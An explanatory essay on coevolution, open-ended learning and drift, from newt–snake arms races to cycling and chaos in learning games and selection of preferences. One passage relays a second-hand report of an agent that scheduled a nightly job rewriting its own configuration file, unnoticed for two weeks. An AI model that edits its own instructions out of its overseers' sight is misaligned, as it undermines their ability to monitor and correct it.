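# Coevolution and open-ended learning: how the behaviour and goals of interacting agents drift

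## What coevolution, open-endedness and drift mean

Coevolution is the adaptation of two or more populations or agents to one another, where the success of each depends on what the others currently do. The term comes from biology, where it describes predators and prey, parasites and hosts, and flowers and pollinators. Researchers in artificial intelligence use it for programs that learn by playing against one another, for simulated populations in which successful strategies spread by copying and, more recently, for groups of language-model agents that revise their own instructions or memory in response to each other. In all of these settings, behaviour can move far from where it began, in a direction nobody planned. Sometimes the aim behind the behaviour changes too, which is harder to detect and reverse.

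### An example: newts and garter snakes

Rough-skinned newts on the Pacific coast of North America carry tetrodotoxin, a nerve poison, in their skin. Common garter snakes eat them, and in some places the snakes have mutations in a muscle protein that stop the poison from binding. These snakes can swallow newts that would kill a snake from elsewhere. Biologists measure this resistance by timing a snake over four metres of racetrack, injecting a known dose of the poison, and timing it again. *The geographic mosaic of arms race coevolution is closely matched to prey population structure* (Hague, Stokes and colleagues, 2020) gives two thresholds. If the poison cuts a snake to less than 15% of its normal speed, the snake is helpless or dead and the newt escapes. If the snake keeps more than 85% of its speed, it is unharmed and the newt dies.

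The same amount of toxin is therefore an excellent defence against one population of snakes and worthless against another. *Phenotypic Mismatches Reveal Escape from Arms-Race Coevolution* (Hanifin et al., 2008) compared the two species at 28 sites from British Columbia to southern California. Wherever they were badly mismatched, the snakes had more resistance than they needed against the local newts' toxin. Measuring the newts' toxin, even for decades, would not by itself show how well it protects them.

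Success measured against current opponents or partners, and not against a fixed standard, is relative fitness. (Population geneticists also use the phrase for one genotype's success compared with others in its own population, which is a different comparison.)

Biologists disagree about how much should count as coevolution. Under the strict definition, a trait changes in one population in response to a trait in a second, and the second population then evolves in response to that change. This definition goes back to a 1980 letter by Daniel Janzen, quoted in The Molecular Ecologist's *Don’t ask “When is it coevolution?” — ask “How is it coevolution?”* (2023). A predator that adapts to its prey does not qualify if the prey never adapt back. Yoder (2024), in *How is it coevolution*, calls strict coevolution one of the rarest empirical results in the field. Yoder gives the example of milkweed,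 where biologists measured selection on the plant's production of toxins sixteen years before they measured selection on the ability to store those toxins.

*Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines coevolution in AI systems by two conditions. At least two components of a system must change, and each must put pressure on how the other changes next. Agents that only exchange messages do not qualify. By this definition, neither would a group of agents that all shift together because their developer updated their underlying model.

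### Red Queen dynamics

In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen plotted how long groups of fossil organisms had lasted. The survivorship curves were close to straight lines, which means that a group's chance of extinction hardly depended on its age. This was surprising because younger groups tend to occupy a smaller area and so should die out faster, as Occam's Typewriter's *The Original Red Queen's Hypothesis* (2010) explains. Van Valen proposed a law that the effective environment of any such group "deteriorates at a stochastic constant rate". He reasoned that when one species improves, the species around it are worse off, so they adapt in turn and none gains for long. He named the idea after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice that she must run to stay in the same place. "Red Queen dynamics" therefore means continual adaptation by all parties that leaves their relative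 standing unchanged.

The curves show that extinction is constant, but not that other species cause it. A rival school holds that the main causes are climate and other physical conditions. *Reining in the Red Queen* (Vermeij and Roopnarine, 2013) modelled three interacting species as a game and found that all three kept adapting in only a small minority of outcomes. Red Queen dynamics are therefore one possible result of coevolution, and perhaps not the usual one. Where they do occur, the score alone does not reveal the change, because two players who improve at the same pace keep splitting their games evenly however much their play changes.

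### Autocurricula and self-play

A learner with a fixed task can run out of things to learn. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a solitary version of Go. One player places black stones on a 19 × 19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and once a learner finds it, there is nothing more to learn. If a second player places a white stone after each black one, the task becomes Go, which has occupied people for millennia.

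An autocurriculum is a sequence of new challenges that agents create for one another by adapting, without a designer setting the tasks. Leibo and colleagues define a challenge as a change in the value of one policy (a rule for choosing actions) relative to other policies. For example, when an opponent switches strategy, the old best reply loses value relative to some other reply. A learner that never experiments on purpose and always follows the policy with the highest current value will still end up trying new policies, because the best policy keeps changing. Partners can have the same effect as opponents, since when one member of a team improves, the others have to adjust.

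Self-play is the simplest way to set this up. A model learns against copies or earlier versions of itself, so its opponent always has roughly the right strength. TD-Gammon, the first backgammon program to compete with human experts, learned this way in the 1990s.

Coevolution does not guarantee that the challenges stay new. In rock-paper-scissors, adapting players can cycle through the same three choices indefinitely. Self-play programs can fall into a similar loop when the newest version forgets how to beat a much older one, so that tricks that had died out start to work again. Designers usually guard against this by training the program against a large and varied set of old versions as well as the latest.

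### Open-endedness

A cycle changes endlessly without producing anything new, and definitions of open-endedness try to capture what it lacks. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) define open-endedness relative to an observer. The observer watches a system produce a sequence of artefacts, such as aircraft designs, game strategies or scientific papers, and tries to predict later ones. The system is open-ended for that observer if the sequence is both novel and learnable.

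Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error in predicting artefact number T after seeing only the artefacts up to time t, and E for the average over any randomness in the system. Novelty is the condition

∀t, ∀T > t, ∃T′ > T : E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

In words: freeze the observer's knowledge at any time t and pick any later artefact, and somewhere further on there is another that the frozen observer predicts worse. Plenty of artefacts in between may be easy. Learnability is the condition

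∀T, ∀t < T, ∀t′ with t < t′ < T : E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

which means that, for any given artefact, an observer who has seen more of the history predicts it better.

A noisy television shows why the definition requires both novelty and learnability. An observer can learn the statistics of the dots in pure static, but after that, later frames are no harder to predict than earlier ones, so the static is no longer novel. If someone keeps switching the set to an arbitrary new kind of noise, each switch may be a surprise, but the old channels carry no information about the next, so the sequence is not learnable.

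Taken literally, the learnability condition is very demanding, because a single extra observation that does not help breaks it. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a looser version, in which a longer history may make a prediction worse, but only with small probability.

Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on who observes it and for how long. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is open-ended for expert human players. Its successive versions chose winning moves that professionals would rarely have considered, and later versions still beat people who had improved by studying earlier ones. An oracle that already knew perfect play would find nothing new in this kind of sequence. An average player would at some point stop learning from it, because the moves would have become too strange to copy. AdA, an agent trained on a space of 25 billion possible tasks in a simulated 3D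 world, began to run short of novelty after about a month of training, so Hughes and colleagues class it as open-ended over a month but not over longer periods.

Researchers in artificial life, who try to reproduce lifelike evolution in software, take a rival approach and examine a system's mechanism instead of its output. In 2014 Lisa Soros and Kenneth Stanley proposed four conditions that an evolving system must meet to be open-ended. Individuals must satisfy some minimal criterion before they can reproduce. Their evolution must create new ways of satisfying it. They must make their own decisions about how to interact with the world, and the way the system represents them must not limit how complex they can become. These conditions are only necessary, so a system might meet all four and still not be open-ended. Researchers can check many of them by inspecting the system, whereas the 2024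 definition requires an observer to make predictions. The 2024 definition, however, also covers systems that do not evolve in the biological sense.

Neither definition includes goals. AlphaGo's goal, to win at Go, stayed the same throughout training, and a system could also acquire a new goal and then never do anything new again.

### Four changes that share one name

Drift, in the broad sense, is a sustained change of behaviour away from a stated reference point in the course of interaction. The reference point does need stating, because agents can drift from how they behaved last week while moving closer to how humans behave, or to what their designers asked for. Writers apply the word to at least four different changes:

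- New behaviour under an unchanged reward. AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo that also plays chess, changed its favourite openings during training, and Leibo and colleagues note that some of those it played most at intermediate stages had disappeared by the later ones. The rules for winning never changed.
- A changed reward. In PEBBLE, a training method that Zong and colleagues describe, a separate model learns to score behaviour from comparisons between pairs of recordings. Whenever that model changes, the method rescores the stored recordings, so identical behaviour can earn a different reward after an update.
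- A changed goal inside a trained model. The usual illustration is an analogy, which Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, repeat: evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but what humans actually pursue includes sugar.
- Changed memory or norms with unchanged weights (the numerical parameters that training sets). Sheth and colleagues relay a report of an agent built on OpenClaw, software for running autonomous language-model agents. The agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and it took two weeks for anyone to notice the change in its behaviour.

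The OpenClaw story is second-hand. It involves a single agent and no other party that adapts, so it is an example of changed memory but not of coevolution.

The word "objective" is ambiguous in this subject. It can mean what developers train an agent for, what some process selects it for, or what the agent is disposed to pursue, and these can easily differ. A company might train a language model to solve users' problems and keep in service whichever version users rate most highly, while the model itself is disposed to agree with whoever is talking to it. A claim that the objective drifted therefore leaves out important information unless it specifies which objective. A chess program that adopts new openings will still predictably try to win, but if its goal changes, even that is no longer predictable.

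A separate matter is the adaptation channel, meaning the part of the system that changes. There are four:

- model weights, which change through training
- memory and context, including stored notes, prompts and tools
- the make-up of the population, as some agents survive or multiply and others disappear
- the reward itself

Zong and colleagues make finer distinctions. They treat an agent as a model plus a "harness" of memory, tools, skills, prompts and workflows, and say the agent has changed when either part changes. They also include the organisation of the group (who has which role and who talks to whom), the tasks and surroundings, and the update mechanism itself, which a few experimental systems can now revise.

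Channels and kinds of drift do not match up one to one. Further training changes a model's weights, which may give it new tactics or a new goal. A population can also drift without any individual changing, if one type of agent multiplies faster than another.

### Telling chance from selection

Geneticists use "drift" more narrowly, to mean change by chance. In a finite population, some variants happen to leave more copies than others, so over generations a variant can take over or vanish without being any better or worse. The effect is strongest in small populations. Selection spreads a variant because it does better. Both processes can carry a population far from its starting point, but they call for different responses. If someone reverses a change that selection favours without changing the payoffs, the change will tend to return, whereas a change that arose by chance has no such tendency.

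Newt toxicity and snake resistance rise and fall together along the coast, as they would under mutual adaptation, but only the snakes show evidence of having adapted to the other species. Hague, Stokes and colleagues sampled 169 snakes and 138 newts at nine sites and compared their traits with a neutral baseline. They built the baseline from 1,027 points in the snake genome and 3,634 in the newt genome that showed no sign of selection, so differences at those points reflect how far the populations have diverged through history and chance. Snake resistance departed from the baseline and tracked the toxicity of the local newts, as expected under selection. Newt toxicity mostly followed the baseline. Genetic structure accounted for about 86% of its variation between sites, and once the analysis allowed for that, the resistance of the local snakes explained no additional variation.

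With only nine sites, and with ancestry and climate both changing along the same coastline, their effects cannot be cleanly separated. In one of the two statistical methods, the effect of newt toxin on the snakes also disappeared after accounting for the snakes' ancestry. Still, the evidence that newts have evolved in response to the snakes is much weaker than the matching traits suggest, and Janzen's definition requires that response too.

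An experimenter can do better by planning the comparison from the start. The obvious choice is a baseline without interaction, where the same agents run for the same length of time, but alone or with partners that cannot adapt. Hague, Avila and colleagues (2016), in *Toxicity and population structure of the Rough‐Skinned Newt*, used a natural version of this baseline by studying newts in areas where the resistant snake does not live. Northfield and Ives (2013) describe a more controlled laboratory version with bacteria and a virus that infects them. The virus persisted when only its environment changed and when only the bacteria could evolve, but it died out when both happened together. Only the comparison with bacteria that could not evolve shows that their evolution contributed. In a simulated population, the experimenter can also test for luck directly by copying agents at random, regardless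 of their scores, and measuring how far their behaviour drifts.

Repeated runs from the same starting point also help separate chance from selection. Chance should scatter the runs, whereas a consistent direction points to selection or to a bias that all the agents share, such as one from the same underlying language model. Scatter does not prove chance, though, because selection can take identical populations to different outcomes if several are stable.

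Because relative fitness hides change, the experiment needs a test that does not adapt along with the agents. Zong and colleagues recommend several measures, including historical cross-play, in which current agents compete against stored earlier versions, and held-out evaluators, which are judges that played no part in the training. An agent that beats its latest rivals but loses to an earlier version of itself may well be cycling through strategies rather than improving. A chess program that pursues wins will make many of the same moves as one that pursues captures, so a test for a changed goal must also include situations in which the old goal and the suspected new one lead to different actions.

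## Theory: why learners that adapt to each other may never settle

In many games, learners that adapt to each other never reach a Nash equilibrium, even when the payoffs never change and every learner keeps the same objective, its own payoff. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one, if players can choose at random with set probabilities. Economists have often assumed that players eventually reach one. If learners always did, anyone who knew the payoffs could work out the possible end states without following the learning.

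### Cycling in matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins a point from the evader if the coins agree, and loses one if they differ. An opponent can exploit any predictable habit, so the only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads half the time.

Let x be the matcher's chance of heads and y the evader's. Heads earns the matcher 2y − 1 points on average and tails earns 1 − 2y, so heads is better by 4y − 2. For the evader, heads is better by −(4x − 2). In replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary biology, the share of a strategy grows at a rate equal to its current share times the margin by which it beats the average payoff. Here that gives

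dx/dt = x(1 − x)(4y − 2)

dy/dt = −y(1 − y)(4x − 2)

The model was built for populations, but Sato, Akiyama and Farmer explain in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game* (2002) that two individuals who learn by reinforcement follow equations of the same form when their learning steps are very small.

Suppose the matcher starts at x = 0.8 and the evader at y = 0.5. The evader gains by avoiding heads, so y falls. Once y is below 0.5, the matcher does better with tails, so x falls too. Once the matcher favours tails, the evader turns back to heads, and the matcher follows again.

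The product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) shows whether this chase ever winds down. It is 0.0625 at the equilibrium, its highest value, and zero whenever either player is certain to choose one side. The logarithms of its two halves change at the rates

d/dt ln[x(1 − x)] = (1 − 2x)(4y − 2) = −2(1 − 2x)(1 − 2y)

d/dt ln[y(1 − y)] = −(1 − 2y)(4x − 2) = +2(1 − 2x)(1 − 2y)

These cancel, so the product stays constant. At the start it is 0.16 × 0.25 = 0.04. Whenever x passes 0.5, y(1 − y) must equal 0.16, so y is either 0.2 or 0.8. Play moves from (0.8, 0.5) through (0.5, 0.2), (0.2, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.8), back to the start, and repeats forever. It can't spiral in to the equilibrium because the product there is different. An observer may or may not report drift, depending on when they look.

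Real learners update in discrete steps, which take them off the loop. In the standard discrete version, multiplicative weights, each player multiplies the odds of heads by e raised to the step size times the current advantage of heads. With a step size of 0.5, the evader's chance of heads drops from 0.5 to about 0.35 in one step, and the product falls from 0.04 to 0.037, then to 0.033 after the next step. On a plot of one player's log-odds against the other's, the loop curves outwards everywhere and each step follows a straight line along its tangent, so the step always lands outside the loop. Play then spirals away from the equilibrium towards longer and longer spells of near-certain heads or tails. Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't stop it.

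In *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) credit Bailey and Piliouras (2018) with showing this kind of divergence in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. They also list learning rules that do converge in such games, including optimistic mirror descent, in which each player keeps track of the last two rounds instead of one. So the cycling in matching pennies comes from the learning rule as well as the game.

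Step size, or learning rate, can also affect whether agents settle in population games. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* gives an example with two groups of equal size, one of which learns three times as fast as the other. At low learning rates, the system settles to a fixed point. As both rates rise in proportion, it becomes unstable or chaotic.

### Chaos in rock-paper-scissors

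Two numbers describe the whole state of matching pennies, so its path lies in a square. A continuous path in a plane cannot cross itself, and by the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem it therefore has few possible behaviours other than approaching a point or a loop. In rock-paper-scissors, each player has three probabilities that add up to one, so the two players together have four free numbers, which is enough for chaos to be possible.

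Sato and colleagues studied a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a tie gives one player a small amount ε and takes the same amount from the other. Their example is two broadcasters competing for one time slot, with an audience that prefers sport to news, news to drama and drama to sport. If viewers think one company makes better programmes of each type, that company gains when both show the same type. At equilibrium, each player still chooses each option a third of the time.

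In the simulations, one learner started at 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors. The other started at 50% rock and between 1% and 25% paper. When ε was zero, as in the ordinary game, all the paths were regular, made up of several superimposed cycles. At ε = 0.25, the starts with 1%, 2% and 3% paper led to chaos, while those with 4% and 5% did not. At ε = 0.5, the start with 4% also became chaotic.

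To identify chaos, Sato and colleagues computed Lyapunov exponents, the average rates at which neighbouring paths separate or converge. The largest exponent at ε = 0.25 was 0.049 per unit of time, so a small error grows tenfold about every 47 units. A forecaster who measures the starting point to one part in a million can predict the players' probabilities to within 0.1 for roughly 235 units. Measuring a thousand times more precisely, to one part in a billion, extends the forecast to about 376 units, which is only 60% longer. Regular and chaotic paths also lie arbitrarily close together, so there is no general way to tell in advance which kind a given starting point will produce.

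When the two tie payoffs do not sum to zero, the game is no longer zero-sum. With tie payoffs of −0.1 and 0.05, the learners drift towards a cycle in which they play rock almost all the time, then paper, then scissors, staying with each move longer than the last. With 0.1 and −0.05, the stays still lengthen on average, but irregularly.

Sato and colleagues also conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners will end up either at an equilibrium or in chaos, because in both cases prediction offers no further advantage. A regular cycle shouldn't last, since an opponent with even a crude ability to extrapolate can exploit it. However, the learners in their own study do not extrapolate.

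Small changes in the setting can create chaos or remove it. Griffin, Semonsen and Belmonte (2020), in *Generalized Hamiltonian Dynamics and Chaos in Evolutionary Games on Networks*, found that ordinary rock-paper-scissors is chaotic for three replicator learners connected in a triangle, though not for two. Chakraborty, Agarwal and Chakraborty (2023), in *Replicator-mutator dynamics of Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, added mistakes to the learning. Some patterns of mistakes came with chaos, while others suppressed it and led the players to the equilibrium.

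### How common is failure to converge?

Rock-paper-scissors might be a special case. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, a preprint of work published in 2013, tested this by drawing payoffs at random for two players with 50 possible moves each. Each player keeps a score Q for every move and updates it after each round:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + the move's expected payoff against the opponent's current strategy

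The chance of playing a move is proportional to e^(βQ), so a larger β makes players favour the leading move more strongly. Players forget past rounds at a rate α. When α is 0 they weigh all of history equally, and when it is 1 they remember only the latest round. Γ measures how the two players' payoffs are related, where −1 means zero-sum and 0 means unrelated.

The failure rate depends on all three quantities. Learning usually settles when the game is close to zero-sum and the players forget quickly, and usually fails to settle when payoffs are unrelated and memories are long. For a given game, the result depends mainly on the ratio of α to β. Near the boundary between the two regimes, the outcome varies from one random game to the next, but further away it is fairly consistent. Matching pennies fits this pattern because, although the game is zero-sum, replicator learners never forget anything.

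In the most chaotic cases, a player could choose a move very often for a short time, then with a probability as low as 10⁻⁷² for a long time. Galla and Farmer found the most complex behaviour at Γ ≈ −0.6, when players' interests are moderately opposed, but say they do not understand why.

Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the model. In their examples with three players, 20 moves each and Γ = −0.5, the outcome depended on α, which is smaller when memory is longer. Play quickly reached a fixed point with α = 0.1, but fell into a cycle with 0.038, mild chaos with 0.037, and, with 0.01, chaos so strong that the probability of a move could vary by a factor of 10²⁰. When payoffs were positively correlated and memories long, learning settled at one of many possible fixed points. The range of parameters for which all starting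 points lead to the same fixed point shrinks towards nothing as the number of players grows.

I'd be careful about treating this as a forecast for real groups of agents. Random payoffs have no structure beyond the correlation between players, while most games that people care about have plenty. Learners with short memories may also settle at a fixed point because they have lost information rather than because they have found good strategies, since forgetting constantly pulls each player back towards choosing all moves equally often. However, Galla and Farmer compared their parameters with values fitted to human players in experiments and concluded that people may well operate near or inside the chaotic region, though most of those experiments used small games.

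Adding players does not always make learning more chaotic. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) considers games that have a pure equilibrium, one in which nobody randomises. No simple learning rule reaches such an equilibrium in every game that has one. But when there are many players relative to the number of moves each can make, a rule in which players switch to their best reply at random times reaches one in almost all of these games. This doesn't contradict the result of Sanders and colleagues, who take the number of moves to infinity first and use deterministic learners.

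### The impossibility theorem

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) prove in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* that, under certain conditions, no learning rule reaches equilibrium in every game.

A rule in their sense is continuous and deterministic: the players' current strategies fix where they will be at every later time, and a small change in the strategies makes only a small change at any given later time. Every Nash equilibrium must be a resting point. The rule counts as convergent if there is a continuous function V of the players' strategies, called a Lyapunov function, that meets two conditions:

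- V falls strictly along every path as long as play is not at an equilibrium.
- V has the same value at all equilibria that belong to one connected set.

The theorem is that at least one game has no convergent rule, in either continuous time or discrete steps. This includes rules not yet invented, because the proof uses only the shape of the set of equilibria. The game in the proof has two players with three moves each. Each cell of the payoff table gives the row player's payoff, then the column player's.

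| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Row 2 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Row 3 | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

This game has many ties, so one player can often change strategy without losing any payoff while the pair stays at equilibrium. The equilibria form a six-sided loop that runs from row 1 and column 1 through five other corners and back. The space of all strategies is a solid block with no holes, so we can stretch a film across the loop inside it. A convergent rule would have to move the whole block, including the film, into a thin tube around the loop without tearing the film or moving the loop. But the tube has a hole in the middle that no film inside the tube can cover, so the rule can't exist.

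Exact ties are rare, and games without them, called nondegenerate, always have a convergent rule. The players pick one equilibrium and move straight towards it, slowing to a stop at any equilibrium. They are not really learning, since they must know the answer before they start. Milionis and colleagues also prove a version of the theorem for approximate equilibria. It holds for a whole range of games rather than just isolated ones, but needs the stronger assumption that play rests at every approximate equilibrium. The theorem does not apply to rules that use chance. Players who keep jumping to random strategies will eventually land near an equilibrium, though it may take exponentially long.

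Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, narrow the result further. The theorem relies on the strictest of several definitions of convergence, and suitable rules do exist if every path need only end at some equilibrium. The two families of rules they describe are impractical, because computing a single step would require solving a problem that computer scientists believe has no fast solution. They conjecture that the same is true of any rule that reaches equilibrium in every game, in the sense that if players could compute each step quickly, then P = PPAD. P is the class of problems with fast solutions, and PPAD is a class that includes finding a Nash equilibrium. The conjecture is unproven, and it is hard to prove because it covers even rules that take exponentially many steps.

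As of 2026, no known learning rule is both practical to compute and guaranteed to reach equilibrium in every game, but nobody has proved in general that such a rule is impossible.

### Games that imitate other systems

Failing to reach an equilibrium matters more because learning does not always do one of a few familiar things instead, as Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2021) prove in *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex*. Their result covers any system of finitely many smooth differential equations whose state stays inside a simplex (a triangle, a tetrahedron or the equivalent in higher dimensions), or inside a region that can be smoothly reshaped into one. For any such system, any error greater than zero and any finite length of time, there is a payoff matrix for which replicator dynamics, started from the corresponding state, tracks a smoothly reshaped copy of the system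 to within that error for that time.

For example, they built a game with 11 strategies whose learning dynamics contain an exact copy of the Lorenz system, a set of three equations famous for its chaotic behaviour. The learner also has vanishing regret, which means that over time its average payoff is as good as that of the best single strategy in hindsight. A developer who monitored only regret would see the learning succeed, with no sign that the behaviour was chaotic.

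Because games include such varied systems, any method that could forecast learning in all of them would also have to forecast nearly any smooth system. The theorem shows that such games are possible but not that they are common. The required matrix must be specially constructed and may be very large, and the guarantee holds only for a chosen length of time. The random-game simulations are better evidence of what is typical, despite their limitations.

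### Games in which learning does settle

The players in matching pennies settle if we change one sign. If the evader is also rewarded when the coins match, the second equation becomes dy/dt = y(1 − y)(4x − 2). Both players now converge to always playing heads from x = 0.8, y = 0.5, and to always playing tails from x = 0.2, y = 0.5.

The coin example is a potential game, meaning that whenever one player alone changes strategy and gains, a single function of everyone's strategies rises by the same amount. Here the function is the payoff that both players share. If players improve one at a time, the function keeps rising, and because there are finitely many combinations of moves, it must eventually stop. Biggar and colleagues list potential games among the few classes of games proved to converge, along with two-player zero-sum games and two-player games in which one player has only two moves.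 Each result covers particular learning rules, so replicator learners can still circle in a zero-sum game.

Which equilibrium the players of a potential game reach can depend on where they start, as it does with the coins. The argument that they settle also assumes that they take small steps or change one at a time. Two friends who want to meet can miss each other indefinitely if both switch cafés at once, each going to the one where the other was the day before.

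*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes roughly transitive games, where a player who beats a stronger opponent also beats a weaker one, from games with cycles. In a roughly transitive game, self-play produces stronger and stronger agents. In a game with cycles, such as rock-paper-scissors, "stronger" has no clear meaning unless the opponent is specified.

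Most games combine differences in overall strength with cycles, and a short calculation separates them. Suppose that over a long series, program A finishes 4 games ahead of B, B finishes 4 ahead of C, and A finishes only 2 ahead of C. Rate each program by its average margin against all three, counting zero against itself. The ratings are 2 for A, 0 for B and −2 for C. Ratings alone would put A ahead of B by 2, B ahead of C by 2, and A ahead of C by 4. Subtracting these margins from the actual ones leaves a pure cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 2.

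*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) proves that every game in which one side's gain is the other's loss splits in exactly one way into a difference of ratings and a remainder that averages to zero for every strategy. The paper uses this split to align language models with preferences that may be cyclic. The averages weight all strategies equally, so if the pool contains many near-copies of one strategy, beating that strategy counts for more and the ratings change. Even the "skill" part therefore depends on which opponents we include, much as relative fitness does.

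*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) argues that chess, Go, StarCraft II and many other games people actually play share a structure shaped like a spinning top. Height represents skill, and width represents the variety of strategies that beat one another in cycles at a given skill level. The top is widest in the middle and narrows towards expert play. This would explain why self-play can reach such a high level in Go and still cycle among strategies for long periods on the way. Many textbook games lack this shape. In matching pennies, for instance, strategies beat one another in cycles, but there is no skill to gain.

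*A-PSRO* (2023) notes that methods following the direction of steepest improvement often stall among strategies that beat each other in a cycle, even in games with a ladder of skill.

### Which forecasts survive

When learning is chaotic, nobody can forecast its exact path far ahead, because any error in measuring the start eventually swamps the forecast. Averages often survive. In matching pennies,

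d/dt ln[x/(1 − x)] = 4y − 2

Over one loop x returns to its starting value, so the total change on the left is zero and y must average one half. By the same argument x averages one half. The matcher's payoff, (2x − 1)(2y − 1), also averages zero over a loop, which is what the matcher would earn at equilibrium. Sato and colleagues note that average payoffs also match equilibrium payoffs in zero-sum rock-paper-scissors, even on chaotic paths. The payoff in any single round can be far from the average, so a player who dislikes risk would prefer the equilibrium.

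In games that are not zero-sum, vanishing regret for all players guarantees only that the long-run frequencies of their joint moves approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. These are patterns of joint play in which no player would have done better by committing in advance to one fixed move. This set can be much larger than the set of Nash equilibria, so knowing that average play approaches it may not narrow down the outcome much.

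Some running averages never settle. When a single population plays rock-paper-scissors against itself, the length of each successive stay near rock, paper or scissors can grow exponentially. The latest stay then always makes up a large part of the whole history, so the average keeps swinging with it.

Chaotic learning can also stay within firm bounds. The conserved quantity that Sato and colleagues give for their zero-sum game amounts to the product of all six probabilities, the counterpart of x(1 − x)y(1 − y). For the start with 1% paper, this product is about 0.000077. Although the path is unpredictable, no probability can ever fall below roughly 0.8%, because the product would then be too small even with the most favourable values of the other five. This bound depends on continuous learning, however. In matching pennies, the corresponding product shrinks over time when learning happens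 in discrete steps.

The overall pattern of chaotic play may also be predictable from data. *Data-Scarce Identification of Game Dynamics via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2023) describes a model fitted to observations of this game with ε = 0.25. Slices through the fitted model's paths were almost indistinguishable from slices through the true ones. A forecaster could use such a model to estimate how often each situation arises, even without knowing when.

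For games in general, *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets* proposes predicting that play will approach the set of chain recurrent states, rather than a Nash equilibrium. A state is chain recurrent if the dynamics can return to it with the help of occasional nudges, however small the nudges must be. A theorem that Charles Conley published in 1978 shows that every path of a dynamical system approaches the set of such states. The prediction is therefore always correct, but it can be uninformative. In matching pennies with replicator learners, for example, every pair of strategies is chain recurrent, so the prediction rules nothing out.

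## Theory: how selection among interacting agents changes what they want

The learners in matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors keep changing their moves, but each always wants a higher payoff. Goals can change as well if they vary across a population and agents who earn more leave more copies. This selection can favour agents that want something other than payoff, because such agents can end up earning more when results depend on how others respond. Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman argued in the early 1950s that firms which fail to maximise profit go out of business, so economists can treat the survivors as profit-maximisers. That argument is sound for an agent whose results depend only on its own choices.

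Economists study how selection changes preferences with the indirect evolutionary approach, which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced in 1992. Each agent acts on its own preferences. The actions together determine each agent's material payoff, such as money or offspring, and preferences that bring higher material payoffs spread. The agents' preferences can therefore change even though the process always selects for material payoff.

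Güth (1995), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*, applied the approach to retaliation that comes too late to prevent any harm. Suppose a farmer has 10 sacks of grain and a neighbour can steal 2. If the farmer then retaliates, he loses 1 more sack and the neighbour loses 3. A farmer who cares only about grain won't retaliate, because he would have 7 sacks instead of 8, and a neighbour who knows this will steal. If the neighbour knows that the farmer enjoys revenge, he leaves the grain alone and the farmer keeps all 10. Neither farmer ever retaliates, so the difference in what they want changes only the neighbour's behaviour.

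### A duopoly in which pure profit-seekers die out

Two firms sell the same good, which costs nothing to make. They produce q₁ and q₂, and the price is 1 − q₁ − q₂, so firm 1's profit is q₁(1 − q₁ − q₂). Suppose a firm may also like output for its own sake, so that firm 1 maximises

q₁(1 − q₁ − q₂) + b₁q₁

where b₁ is the strength of its taste for output. Setting the derivative with respect to q₁ to zero gives 1 + b₁ − 2q₁ − q₂ = 0. Firm 2's condition is the same with the labels swapped, and solving the two together gives

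q₁ = (1 + 2b₁ − b₂)/3

When both firms want only profit, each produces a third and earns 0.111. If a mutant with b = 0.25 replaces one of them, it produces 0.5, and the profit-seeker cuts back to 0.25 because the extra output has lowered the price. The mutant earns 0.125 and its rival 0.0625. While mutants are rare, almost every firm's rival is a profit-seeker, so mutants average about 0.125 against 0.111 for profit-seekers, and they spread.

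The mutant gains only because its rival cuts its output in response. If the rival had kept producing a third, the mutant would have earned just 0.083 from its output of 0.5.

To find where selection stops, put the outputs into the profit formula:

profit of firm 1 = (1 + 2b₁ − b₂)(1 − b₁ − b₂)/9

This is highest when b₁ = (1 − b₂)/4. The best value is 0.25 against a pure profit-seeker, and it falls as the rival puts more weight on output. The only value that is the best reply to itself is 0.2. When both firms have this value, each produces 0.4 and earns 0.08. A pure profit-seeker that entered this population would earn 0.071, so it could not spread.

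Selection for profit has therefore produced firms that want something besides profit, and all of them earn less than the firms they replaced. Their customers are better off because the price has fallen from 0.33 to 0.2.

Whether the players lose or gain depends on the kind of game. The duopoly is a limiting case of an example in *What to Maximize If You Must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2002), where a coefficient between −1 and 1 sets how strongly one player's action lowers the return on the other's. When the coefficient is −0.5, each player's effort raises the return on the other's effort, and the paper's formula gives a stable taste for effort of about 0.09. One player's extra effort then encourages the other to do more, and each gets a payoff of about 0.463, compared with 0.444 without the taste for effort.

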